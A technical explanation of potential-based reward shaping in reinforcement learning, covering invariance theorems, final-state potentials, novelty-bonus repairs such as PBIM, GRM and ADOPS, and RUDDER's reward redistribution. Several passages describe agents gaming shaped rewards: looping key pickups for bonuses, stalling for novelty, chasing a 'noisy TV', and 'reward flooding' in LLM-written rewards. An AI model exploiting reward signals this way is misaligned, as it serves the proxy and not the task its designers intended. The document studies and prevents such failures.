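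Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the same equation with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

This holds in every state, so a robot that strays into the mud still learns to keep going. Shaping also lowers the value of every fixed policy in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal and the ranking of the others does not change. The guarantee is therefore useful even for an agent that never reaches the optimum.

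In the necessity half of the theorem, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any additive step bonus that isn't potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". This means that no other form is safe for all transition probabilities. Bahrpeyma warns against reading it as a claim that all useful shaping must be potential-based. The bonus of 0.2 for the yard, for example, is harmless but isn't potential-based.

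The original necessity result assumes the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping often remains the only safe choice even when the designer knows which transitions are possible.

The theorem requires the environment's graph of possible transitions to have "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, there are two different actions, one of which can lead to the first and the other to the second. Under this condition, an additive step bonus preserves the optimal policies in all compatible environments exactly when it comes from a bounded potential. For example, the theorem applies when a designer knows that the task is a grid but not where the walls are or how often moves fail.

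This follows from the zero-reward argument. If two routes from the same state have different total bonuses, the agent can choose between them in some compatible environment. If that environment has no other reward, both routes are optimal before shaping, and shaping makes one of them suboptimal.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless if the agent has no control over the transition it rewards. Suppose a game opens with a dice roll, and the player's only action is to roll. A bonus for rolling a six is harmless because no decision affects it. Jenner and colleagues leave open how far their assumptions can be weakened.

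If a bonus is potential-based, any two two-step routes with the same start and end must have the same discounted total. Suppose a designer gives a bonus of 1 for each step up a grid and −1 for each step down, with γ = 0.9. Going up and then right earns 1, but going right and then up earns 0.9, so the bonus is not potential-based. The designer used height as the potential Φ but gave Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) also finds that, when there is discounting, the form without γ needs tuning to specific transition probabilities.

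### Potentials on final states

Jenner and colleagues assume that episodes last forever and model a final state as one that leads back to itself. Each pass through this loop adds a shaping reward of γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N). With discounting, these rewards sum to −γᴺΦ(s_N), which cancels the term left over from the telescoping sum. Real training usually stops when the agent reaches the final state, so the agent never receives these rewards and keeps a bonus that depends on where the episode ended.

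Grześ gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent can reach either in one step from a state with a potential of 0. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ > 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

Entering an intermediate state adds its potential to the agent's return, and leaving subtracts it. The agent never leaves a final state, so that state's potential is not cancelled. Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 fixes this, because the last step then subtracts the previous state's potential without adding a new one.

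Two similar-looking conditions don't solve the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell left the bonus undefined for actions taken in a goal state, but the agent takes no actions there. In his earlier thesis, Grześ proposed giving no bonus on the step into the goal. The agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the goal, so the problem returns if a designer assigns the 1,000 and the 10 to those states instead.

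Without discounting, all final states can have the same non-zero potential, since every episode then ends with the same extra amount. The goal in Klassen's bicycle example has a potential of 9, which is harmless because there is only one goal. With discounting, the extra amount is larger for shorter episodes. Suppose the designer of the parcel task gives every final state a potential of 10:

| Route | Original value | Expected value of γᴺ × 10 | Sum |
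|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 9 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.10 | 17.10 |
| Yard, pushing on | 8.72 | (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81) × 10 = 8.82 | 17.54 |

The expected bonuses differ by 0.72, which is more than the gap of 0.28, and the robot switches to the yard.

Time limits create final states too. If training cuts an episode off after 1,000 steps, the potential has to be 0 in whatever state the agent has reached, though the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns the potential, the designer must explicitly set the final potential to 0, because learning won't necessarily produce that value.

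The problem also arises in tasks with several agents. Grześ describes a game in which two players make two moves each and share a payoff of 10, 9 or −10. The outcome worth −10 is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Without discounting, a potential above 20 on that final state would make it the best outcome for both players and create a new equilibrium there.

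### Recent claims of invariance

Some recent work relies on the theorem without meeting its condition on final states. In *PhysEDA*, Yang (2026) trains an agent to place capacitors on a chip to steady its voltage. A simulator scores only the finished layout, so Yang adds potential-based shaping. The potential is higher when capacitors are close to a measuring point and lower when they crowd together.

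Yang's proof compares trajectories with the same start and the same end. These trajectories receive equal bonuses, but the agent also chooses between final layouts with different potentials. Suppose layout A has a simulator score of 15 and a potential of 1, and layout B has a score of 14 and a potential of 3. With no discounting and full-strength shaping, A totals 16 and B totals 17, so shaping favors B even though A has the higher simulator score. The claim that any potential preserves the optimal policy is therefore false for this method.

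The damage may be small in practice. In the capacitor task, Yang lowers the shaping weight from 1 to 0 over the 200 training epochs, so the final updates use almost the original reward. On the larger grid, shaping improved the simulator's score from −15.70 to −17.40, where lower is better. This shows that the bonus was useful, but not that the agent fully unlearned any preference it had developed for high-potential layouts.

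Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Robo-Dopamine* that their reward shaping preserves the optimal policy for robots that learn from a progress score. A vision-language model estimates the score, which runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the goal. With one demonstration of a new task, the system raised a robot's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts.

If this score serves as the potential, invariance requires setting it to 0 whenever an episode ends, in success or failure. Otherwise the robot can gain reward from near misses. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and policy A succeeds 50% of the time but otherwise makes no progress. Policy B succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise gets 80% of the way. Adding the final progress score gives A a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and B a value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, so training favours the policy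 that succeeds less often. Tan and colleagues also compute each estimate partly from the previous one, so it depends on history, while the 1999 theorem covers only potentials that depend on the current state.

### Milestone bonuses

Designers often pay a bonus for reaching a milestone, such as picking up a key. Suppose an agent can get into a house by fetching a key, which works 80% of the time, or by climbing through a window, which works 90% of the time. It can't try both. Getting in pays 1, there is no discounting, and the episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent could also spend the whole episode picking up the key and dropping it again:

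| Bonus | Key | Window | Pick up and drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 for the first pickup | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 for every pickup | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Potential of 0.2 while holding the key | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

A one-time bonus can lower the agent's expected return by at most 0.2, but it still changes the best policy here because it exceeds the gap of 0.1. With a repeated bonus, the agent can earn ten times the reward for the task without entering the house. The potential adds 0.2 when the agent picks up the key and subtracts it when the agent drops the key or the episode ends.

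One-time bonuses are safer when the milestone lies on the best route. If some policy achieves both the highest original return and the highest expected bonus, then any policy that is optimal after shaping must also achieve both. Every such policy is therefore optimal under the original reward, though some originally optimal policies may no longer be optimal after shaping. For example, if the house had no window, the agent would need the key to get in, and a bonus for the first pickup would do no harm. With a per-step penalty or discounting, the bonus can still do harm by making the agent rush to the milestone along a route that is worse overall.

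Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied bonuses that language models wrote for small grid worlds. In one task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A common fault was "reward flooding", in which bonuses pile up without the agent completing the task. The researchers flagged possible cases, where the mean shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, and asked the model to revise its code. With up to three revisions, success reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without shaping. Much of the gain came from describing common faults to the model, whether or not a test had detected them.

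Wang and colleagues explicitly do not claim invariance. They note that a one-time bonus can change which trajectories the agent prefers, and that a bonus at every step can encourage it to delay ending the episode.

A designer who wants the guarantee can base the potential on milestones. Klassen describes a grid in which the agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The state records which flags the agent has, and the potential is −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed. With t = 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag to −4. If the potential is 0 at the goal, the agent earns a total bonus of 36 in every completed episode, whatever route it takes.

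### Learners that score whole episodes

Shaping that cancels completely gives no guidance to a learner that receives only the total reward of each episode, because it changes every total from a given start state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). If Lin and Zhou's agent selected its best episodes by shaped return and shifted the cutoff by that amount, it would keep the same episodes.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) points out that in tasks that reward only reaching a goal, a final potential of 0 gives all finite episodes that miss the goal the same return. For example, a robot that stops one step short of the exit gets the same return as one that never leaves its starting corner.

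Crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it doesn't solve this. From step t onwards, the bonuses sum to −Φ(s_t), which is the same for every action in that state. A good potential can make the estimates less noisy, but it does not favour one action over another.

These bonuses mainly help algorithms that learn from single steps. Q-learning, for example, updates its estimate for a state and action from the immediate reward and its estimates for the next state, so a bonus affects learning before later bonuses cancel it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Bahrpeyma notes that this result applies to learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and shouldn't be assumed for neural networks.

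Experiments with neural networks have had mixed results. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping hardly sped up learning for a simulated humanoid robot, but was much less sensitive to the size of the bonus than ordinary bonuses were. The theory predicts some of this robustness, since doubling a potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, while doubling an ordinary bonus can change them. Bahrpeyma also cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning, although in theory this only shifts every return by the same amount.

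A bonus can guide an agent that learns from whole-episode returns only if its total differs between episodes, which violates the equal-bonus condition in a deterministic environment. Yang's capacitor agent is such a learner because it uses REINFORCE, which weights actions by the returns of sampled episodes. Setting the potential of finished layouts to 0 would have restored the guarantee that optimal policies are preserved, but it would also have removed the part of the bonus that indicated which layouts looked promising.

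Grześ found a similar conflict in R-max, an algorithm that plans with a learned model and assumes that unexplored states are highly valuable. Its planned trajectories stop at unexplored states, so a potential of 0 there doesn't affect where it explores. He proved that non-negative potentials on those states preserve the algorithm's optimism and can direct it to the more promising ones. Explored states need a potential of 0 only if they end the episode.

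Cipollone and colleagues deal with the conflict by training two learners at once. They first solve a simplified version of the task, such as one that tracks rooms instead of exact positions, and use its values as potentials. One learner chooses the actions and trains with these potentials, without setting them to zero at final states. The other trains on the same steps with the original reward, so its optimal policies are the original ones. This second learner converges to an optimal policy if its algorithm can learn from another policy's actions and the first learner keeps trying every action.

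## Bonuses that depend on the history of an episode

Novelty and curiosity bonuses, known as intrinsic motivation, are used to make an agent explore when the task's own reward is rare. They depend on whether the agent has been in a state before, which a potential based only on the current state can't represent. The same step can earn a bonus on the first visit and almost nothing on the tenth, so the bonus is history-dependent and the 1999 invariance theorem doesn't cover it.

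The simplest version counts visits and gives a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a state, where α is a scaling constant. Other versions give a bonus when a neural network predicts the agent's next observation badly. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to match the outputs of another with fixed random weights, and gives a bonus where the match is poor, which tends to be in unfamiliar states. These bonuses depend on both earlier training and the current episode.

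### How a novelty bonus displaces the task

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, work out when a count-based bonus makes an agent procrastinate. Their test environment, DoorKey, is a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. Suppose the agent could finish now, and this is its nth visit to its current tile. Turning on the spot for t steps first is better whenever

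1 − γᵗ < α · [1/(n + 1) + γ/(n + 2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹/(n + t)].

The left side is the return lost by receiving the goal reward later, and the right side is the bonus for staying. With γ = 0.995, each step of delay reduces the return by about 0.005. With α = 0.02 and n = 1, the first extra step adds a bonus of 0.01 and the second adds 0.0067, so the agent should turn twice before finishing.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect the bonus forever by watching a television that flips channels at random, because the television never becomes predictable. A version of this "noisy TV" problem occurs in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents trained with RND seek out danger, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls". The opposite bonus, for predictable observations, can leave an agent staring at a blank wall (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024, *BAMDP Shaping*).

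A designer can shrink the bonus until the bad behaviour stops, but this also weakens the guidance and comes with no general guarantee.

### Potentials that change over time

The first repair allows the potential to change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, add

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

at each step, where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The potentials still cancel along the trajectory if the final one is 0, so the optimal policies stay the same.

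The bonuses cancel only if the departure from a state subtracts the same potential that was used on arrival. Suppose the hallway in the parcel task has a potential of 10 when the robot arrives, and a program raises it to 12 before the robot leaves. The arrival added γ × 10, so the departure must subtract 10. If it subtracts 12 instead, the corridor loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at γ = 0.9, which is more than its lead of 0.28 over the yard.

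Devlin and Kudenko prove that a designer can keep changing the potential, and so keep steering exploration, throughout training without changing the optimal policies. Some researchers had believed that a potential must settle before the agent can, but the demonstrations use random potentials that never settle. Devlin and Kudenko also show that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one for simple learners, isn't equivalent to a choice of initial value estimates, because initial estimates can't reflect later changes.

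### Turning advice into a potential

Designers often find it easier to reward an action than to write down a potential. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to state-action pairs, but an agent can still receive no bonus for following advice. If an expert gives the same action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, an agent that takes that action in both earns a bonus of 1 − 1 = 0 for the undiscounted step between them.

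In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to convert any bonus A(s, a) into a potential automatically. Their agent learns a second value function, Φ, from the negated bonus:

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γ · (average of Φ(s′, a′)).

Rearranging gives γ · (average of Φ(s′, a′)) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). Shaping with Φ therefore adds the intended bonus on average once Φ has settled. They claimed that the optimal policies stay the same if Φ starts at 0.

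They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with advice to move right or down, towards the goal. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes because it learned to collect the bonus without reaching the goal. An agent with the learned potential learned faster than one without advice. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the learned potential also outperformed the other forms of shaping they tried.

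Both tests used good advice, so they couldn't show whether the method resists bad advice. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that it doesn't. Shaping lowers the value of each action by the current Φₜ(s, a), not by the initial Φ₀(s, a). The 2015 derivation is right only for the first state and action of training. After that, Φₜ differs between actions and can change which one looks best. The problem is already visible in the rearranged equation, because if the shaping reward averages A(s, a), the agent is in effect training on the original reward plus the unprotected bonus.

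Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who gives a bonus of 1 for moving away from it. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding Φₜ(s, a) back when choosing actions restored the optimal policy, but then good advice slowed learning. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative, so the correction subtracts more from an advised action than the earlier shaping had added.

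Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the original reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξ · Φ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C per episode until it reaches 0, after which the advice has no direct effect. PIES found the optimal route despite the bad expert, and good advice sped up learning on the larger grid and the cart. However, the researchers tuned C to the advice, using 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one on the small grid. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way.

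### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, keep the bonus throughout training but make it cancel within each episode. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual until the last step and then takes it all back. If the episode has N steps, numbered 0 to N − 1, and Fₜ is the original bonus at step t, the agent receives

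- F′ₜ = Fₜ at every step before the last;
- F′ₜ = −Σ γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺ Fₙ at the last step, summed over all earlier steps n.

The negative exponent makes up for discounting: a bonus paid early counts for more, so the agent must repay a larger amount later.

Take a three-step episode with γ = 0.9. The agent enters a new tile for a bonus of 1, waits there for 0.5, and then steps onto the goal tile, which is also new and would normally pay 1. The last column of the table shows a variant that takes each bonus back one step later:

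| Step | Original bonus | PBIM | Taken back after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 1/0.9 = −0.61 |
| 2 | 1 | −(1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9) = −1.79 | −0.5/0.9 = −0.56 |
| Discounted total | 2.26 | 0 | 0 |

The corrected bonuses total 0 on every trajectory, so all policies have the same expected bonus from the start, however much chance is involved.

The agent also has to choose well in the middle of an episode. For this, Forbes and colleagues derive a more general condition. If the bonus is a difference of potentials, the bonuses still to come from step t have an expected discounted total of

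average of [γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ].

The optimal policies stay the same if, at every step t, this quantity doesn't depend on the current action aₜ. Earlier work satisfied the condition by making each of the two terms independent of the action, for example by setting the final potential to 0. PBIM lets both terms depend on the action but makes their dependence on it cancel out.

In the example, the bonuses after step 0 are worth 0.5 − 0.9 × 1.79 = −1.11. If the agent moves to another new tile at step 1 instead of waiting, it earns 1 there, but the final charge grows to 2.35, so the total is still 1 − 0.9 × 2.35 = −1.11. When discounted back to step 0, this total cancels the bonus from that step, and no later action can change it.

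The proof assumes that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on later actions. Count-based bonuses, prediction error and RND meet this condition. Empowerment, which rewards states from which the agent's future actions have a large effect, generally doesn't meet it.

With PBIM, the last step brings a large penalty because most novelty bonuses are positive, so the agent may at first learn to avoid states near the end of the task. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus from the bonus at each step before the last, which brings the expected final penalty close to 0.

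### Choosing when to take the bonus back

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in the longer 2024 paper, lets the designer choose the timing. The corrected bonus is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ m(t, i), summed over i from 0 to t,

where m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 over the episode, and no repayment can come before the bonus itself. Under these conditions and the same assumption about future actions, the optimal policies don't change. The researchers also prove that GRM can express every potential-based bonus that meets their condition.

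They tested a simple family of methods that cancel each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. D = 0 cancels the bonus immediately, so it provides no guidance. D = 1 gives the last column of the table above, and a very large D gives PBIM. A long delay lets the bonus guide the agent for longer before it learns that the bonus is worth nothing overall, but it also makes the misleading associations harder to unlearn.

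In DoorKey, the agents trained for 10 million steps with PPO and a network with memory. The table gives the average number of steps per episode after training, where "fails" means that nearly every episode ran to the limit of 640 steps:

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | Fails | Fails |
| Original | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | Fails | Fails |
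| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | Fails | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The agent with the original bonus wasted over 20 steps per episode in the two settings where the inequality makes stalling worthwhile. GRM with D = 10 removed the waste in both. In the last setting, it also converged faster, after about 1.2 million steps compared with 6.1 million for the original bonus. The researchers report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not across repeated training runs, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

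They also trained Q-learning agents to walk along a cliff edge to a goal, with RND as the bonus and ten runs per method. This task is easy enough that a bonus can only distract the agent. Without a bonus, the agent found the optimal 13-step route in about 500 episodes. With the original bonus, it needed about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards and learned a longer route. Only the agents with no bonus and those with D = 1 found the optimal route in every run. On a longer cliff, where the researchers expected the bonus to be essential, the agent without a bonus did about as well as the best agent with one.

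### Where repayment fails

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested these repairs on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to do many things right before scoring. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99. To cancel a bonus from the first step, PBIM must multiply it by about 1/0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁹. In DoorKey, with a discount factor of 0.995, the largest factor is about 25.

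Penalties of this size occurred in training. Agents trained with either version of PBIM almost immediately learned to stand still with probability 1 and never scored a point. GRM worked best with the shortest delay, D = 1, but still did significantly worse than the original RND bonus (p = 0.009 with normalisation and 0.031 without).

A version of PIES adapted to fade out the RND bonus itself started well, but its performance fell as the bonus's weight approached 0 halfway through training and never recovered. In this game, the agent still needed the bonus when PIES's guarantee took effect. PIES ended with lower performance than the original bonus, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

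### Bonuses that don't have to cancel

PBIM and GRM require the total of future bonuses to be independent of the current action. This is stricter than necessary, because a bonus can favour some actions without changing which are best. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) uses two conditions that apply in every state and at every time:

1. All policies that are optimal under the original reward have the same value when the bonus is included.
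2. Every action that is suboptimal under the original reward has a combined value strictly below that of the optimal policies.

The proof that such bonuses exist beyond potentials sets the bonus equal to the original reward. This doubles all returns, so the optimal policies don't change. In the parcel task, the corridor is now worth 18 and the yard 17.44. The bonuses still to come are worth 9 after choosing the corridor and 8.72 after choosing the yard, so they depend on the current action. GRM doesn't allow future bonuses to depend on the current action, so it can't produce this bonus.

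Guarantees that hold for every original reward still require equal expected bonuses. ADOPS avoids this requirement because it calculates the bonus from the current task's values, so the bonus changes with the original reward.

To enforce the conditions, the agent keeps separate estimates for the task reward (marked E) and the bonus (marked I). Q is the value of an action and V the value of a state under the current policy. For each step, the program computes

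Ω = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)),

which is the combined value of the state minus the combined value of the action. It then adjusts the bonus F in one of two ways:

- If the action is worse than the current policy on the task reward, the program adds min(0, Ω − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus if it would make the action look as good as the current policy or better.
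- Otherwise, it adds max(0, Ω), which raises the bonus if it would make the action look worse than the current policy.

Suppose the corridor is worth 9 and the yard 8.72, and the robot always takes the corridor. If the designer adds a novelty bonus of 0.5 for the yard, the yard's combined value is 9.22, so Ω = −0.22. The program cuts the bonus to just under 0.28, which keeps the combined value just below 9. A bonus of 0.2 would need no correction. PBIM would take back the whole bonus in either case.

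On Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs per variant, all three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the original RND bonus and significantly higher than PIES, GRM and PBIM. Only one version scored significantly higher than RND (p = 0.038), and it phases the correction in during training because the value estimates are poor at first. Since three versions were tested, this is modest evidence of an advantage over RND. None of these agents is known to be optimal, so the results are about learning speed more than whether the methods preserve optimal policies.

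How task rewards are clipped or scaled also affects whether optimal policies are preserved. Earlier RND experiments clipped each task reward to the range from −1 to 1, so rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 both became 1. The researchers divided rewards by 1,000 instead, which keeps their relative sizes.

### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

Lidayan and colleagues treat the history as part of the state. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the agent starts out not knowing which environment it is in, and the state contains its physical position along with everything it has observed since training began. A whole learning algorithm is then a policy, since it maps each history to an action. A potential φ can depend on the entire history:

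F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

The best achievable value of such a state is its value of opportunity plus its value of information. The value of opportunity is what the physical position would be worth if the agent had learned nothing, and the value of information is what the agent's observations add. Watching a noisy television earns a large prediction-error bonus even though its value of information is 0. Exploring an empty part of a maze has a positive value of information because it narrows the search.

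They prove two guarantees, the first for meta-learning, in which developers train a learning algorithm across many environments. Shaping with φ leaves the set of optimal algorithms unchanged, and Bahrpeyma describes the potential form as both necessary and sufficient for this. However, an optimal algorithm doesn't always find the optimal policy in each environment. In one example, a caterpillar can eat the weed it hatched on or give up some reward to inspect a nearby bush, which is the better food source 10% of the time. If it discounts the future heavily, it should eat the weed without learning whether the bush is better.

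The second guarantee is for an agent learning a single task. If φ is bounded and never decreases during training, then for any ε > 0 there is a point in training after which a policy that is optimal with shaping is within ε of optimal without it. For example, let φ be the number of different states the agent has visited since training began, with episodes of exactly 50 steps and γ = 0.99. The bonuses in an episode total γ⁵⁰φ(end) − φ(start), so each newly discovered state adds 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. Unlike shaping that cancels within each episode, this bonus gives useful guidance even to a learner that receives only whole-episode totals. Once there are no new states to discover, every episode receives the same total, so the bonus no longer favors one policy over another.

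Lidayan and colleagues used the first kind of shaping to help an agent learn an optimal strategy for a family of simple gambling tasks. They used the second in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and reported better exploration without reward hacking.

### What the guarantees assume about value estimates

The theorems compare policies by their true values, but agents act on estimates. The methods differ in what those estimates have to get right:

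| Method | What the learner needs |
|---|---|
| Time-varying potentials | To choose actions by differences in value, not absolute values |
| PIES | Enough training after the advice fades for estimates of the original reward to converge |
| PBIM and GRM | Estimates that account for bonuses the agent has yet to repay |
| ADOPS | Accurate separate estimates for reward and bonus, and training that settles on a policy no single change of action would improve |
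| Potentials over histories, across tasks | A learning algorithm that can use the whole history |
| Potentials over histories, in one task | Training that continues until the potential has almost stopped rising |

The requirement for PBIM and GRM is easy to miss. Suppose an agent can go left for a bonus of 1 or right for a task reward of 0.5. Both lead to the same room, the next step ends the episode, and there is no discounting. PBIM subtracts the 1 on the last step, so going left earns 0 in total and going right earns 0.5. But suppose the agent is a Q-learner that stores one value for the room. If it has gone left half the time, it values the room at −0.5, the average reward on the last step. It then estimates left at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and right at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it chooses left. Going left more often lowers the room's value, but this reduces both estimates equally, so left stays 0.5 higher.

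The agent avoids this error if its state includes the amount of bonus still to be deducted, or if it waits for the whole return before updating its estimates. Reward machines, small automata that track progress through a task, likewise add a summary of the past to the state. The cliff-walking agents were tabular Q-learners, so the error may partly explain why some of them missed the optimal route despite the guarantee.

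ADOPS can fail when the robot's estimates of the task itself are wrong. If the robot overestimates the value of the yard as 9.1, the program treats the yard as better than the corridor and leaves the bonus of 0.5 in place. The correction then preserves the robot's mistaken ranking.

Replay buffers cause a further problem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma warns against updating the arrival state's potential in a stored step while keeping the departure state's old value, because the terms then no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential gives valid shaping at that moment. But each later update to the potential changes the rewards again, so the learner's problem keeps changing, and the invariance theorem does not establish that its estimates will converge.

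## Spreading one trajectory score over its steps

Some environments give a single score at the end of an episode, and the agent has to work out which of its steps contributed to it. Reward redistribution can help by dividing the score among the steps. The new step rewards replace the score, whereas a shaping bonus is added to it.

### Why equal sums are safe

Write r̂ₜ for the part of the score that goes to step t, and G(τ) for the score of the whole trajectory. If the parts add up to G(τ) on every trajectory, then for every policy π

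Σ P(τ | π) · (r̂₀ + r̂₁ + r̂₂ + …) = Σ P(τ | π) · G(τ) = J(π).

Every policy keeps its expected return, so the ranking of policies stays the same, and the optimal policies remain optimal. This holds whatever the probabilities are. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove this result in *RUDDER* and extend it to random scores, such as ratings that depend on who gives them. In that case, it is enough for the parts to add up to the trajectory's average score.

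The proof assumes no discounting. Suppose one route scores 10, split into step rewards of 0 and then 10, and another scores 9, split into 9 and then 0. The first route is better, but an agent that discounts with γ = 0.8 values it at 8 and the second at 9. If the agent discounts, the discounted step rewards have to add up to the original objective.

Even with exact sums and no discounting, a split can mislead a learner if it uses hindsight. Many algorithms credit an action only with the rewards that arrive from that step onwards, because earlier rewards normally can't depend on it. Suppose a language model has written the first half of an answer and is choosing between two endings:

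| Ending | Score | Part for the first half | Part for the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 2 | 6 |

X is better, but a learner that counts only the reward assigned to the ending compares 1 with 6 and learns to write Y. This happens because the choice of ending also changes the reward for the first half. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if the expected reward for each step depends only on what has happened so far. With a causal redistribution, the agent's choice can't affect the reward it has already received, so the action with the highest expected total also has the highest expected reward still to come.

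### RUDDER

RUDDER aims for a split in which the expected future reward is always zero. The agent can then judge an action by the average reward it brings immediately, without waiting for the end of the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a causal split based on consecutive steps has this property exactly when the expected reward for each step is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where Q is the expected score after a given state and action under the current policy. Each step thus receives the change in the expected score. The first step has no predecessor, so it receives the whole of its Q.

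In a version of the parcel task without discounting, the robot receives its reward only as a final score. Taking the corridor gives a score of 10. Taking the yard gives an average score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 if the robot always pushes on through the mud.

| Trajectory | First action | Second action | Final correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, hallway, delivery | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
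| Yard, delivery | 8.8 | – | 1.2 | 10 |
| Yard, mud, push on | 8.8 | −4.8 | 0 | 4 |
| Yard, mud, give up | 8.8 | −8.8 | 0 | 0 |

The first action's reward is enough to show that the corridor is better. After the robot enters the yard, the later rewards average 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 4.8 = 0.

The true Q values are unknown, so RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict an episode's final score after each step. The training is by regression, with a loss that measures the gap between the predicted and actual scores. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction from the previous step. At the end of the episode, RUDDER adds a correction equal to the actual score minus the rewards given so far, so the rewards sum to the actual score even when the predictions are poor.

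The correction helps only if the learner takes it into account. Suppose the network overestimates the yard at 11. A clean run then ends with a correction of −1, which keeps the total at 10. But a learner that uses only the immediate reward compares 11 with 10 and chooses the yard. Some of RUDDER's learning rules use only the immediate reward, while others also estimate the reward still to come.

The network can also give credit to the wrong step. If the last screen of a game shows everything the player has achieved, the network can predict the score from that screen without using the actions that earned it. To discourage this, RUDDER feeds the network the changes between consecutive steps. In Atari games, the network receives the difference between two consecutive frames along with the current frame.

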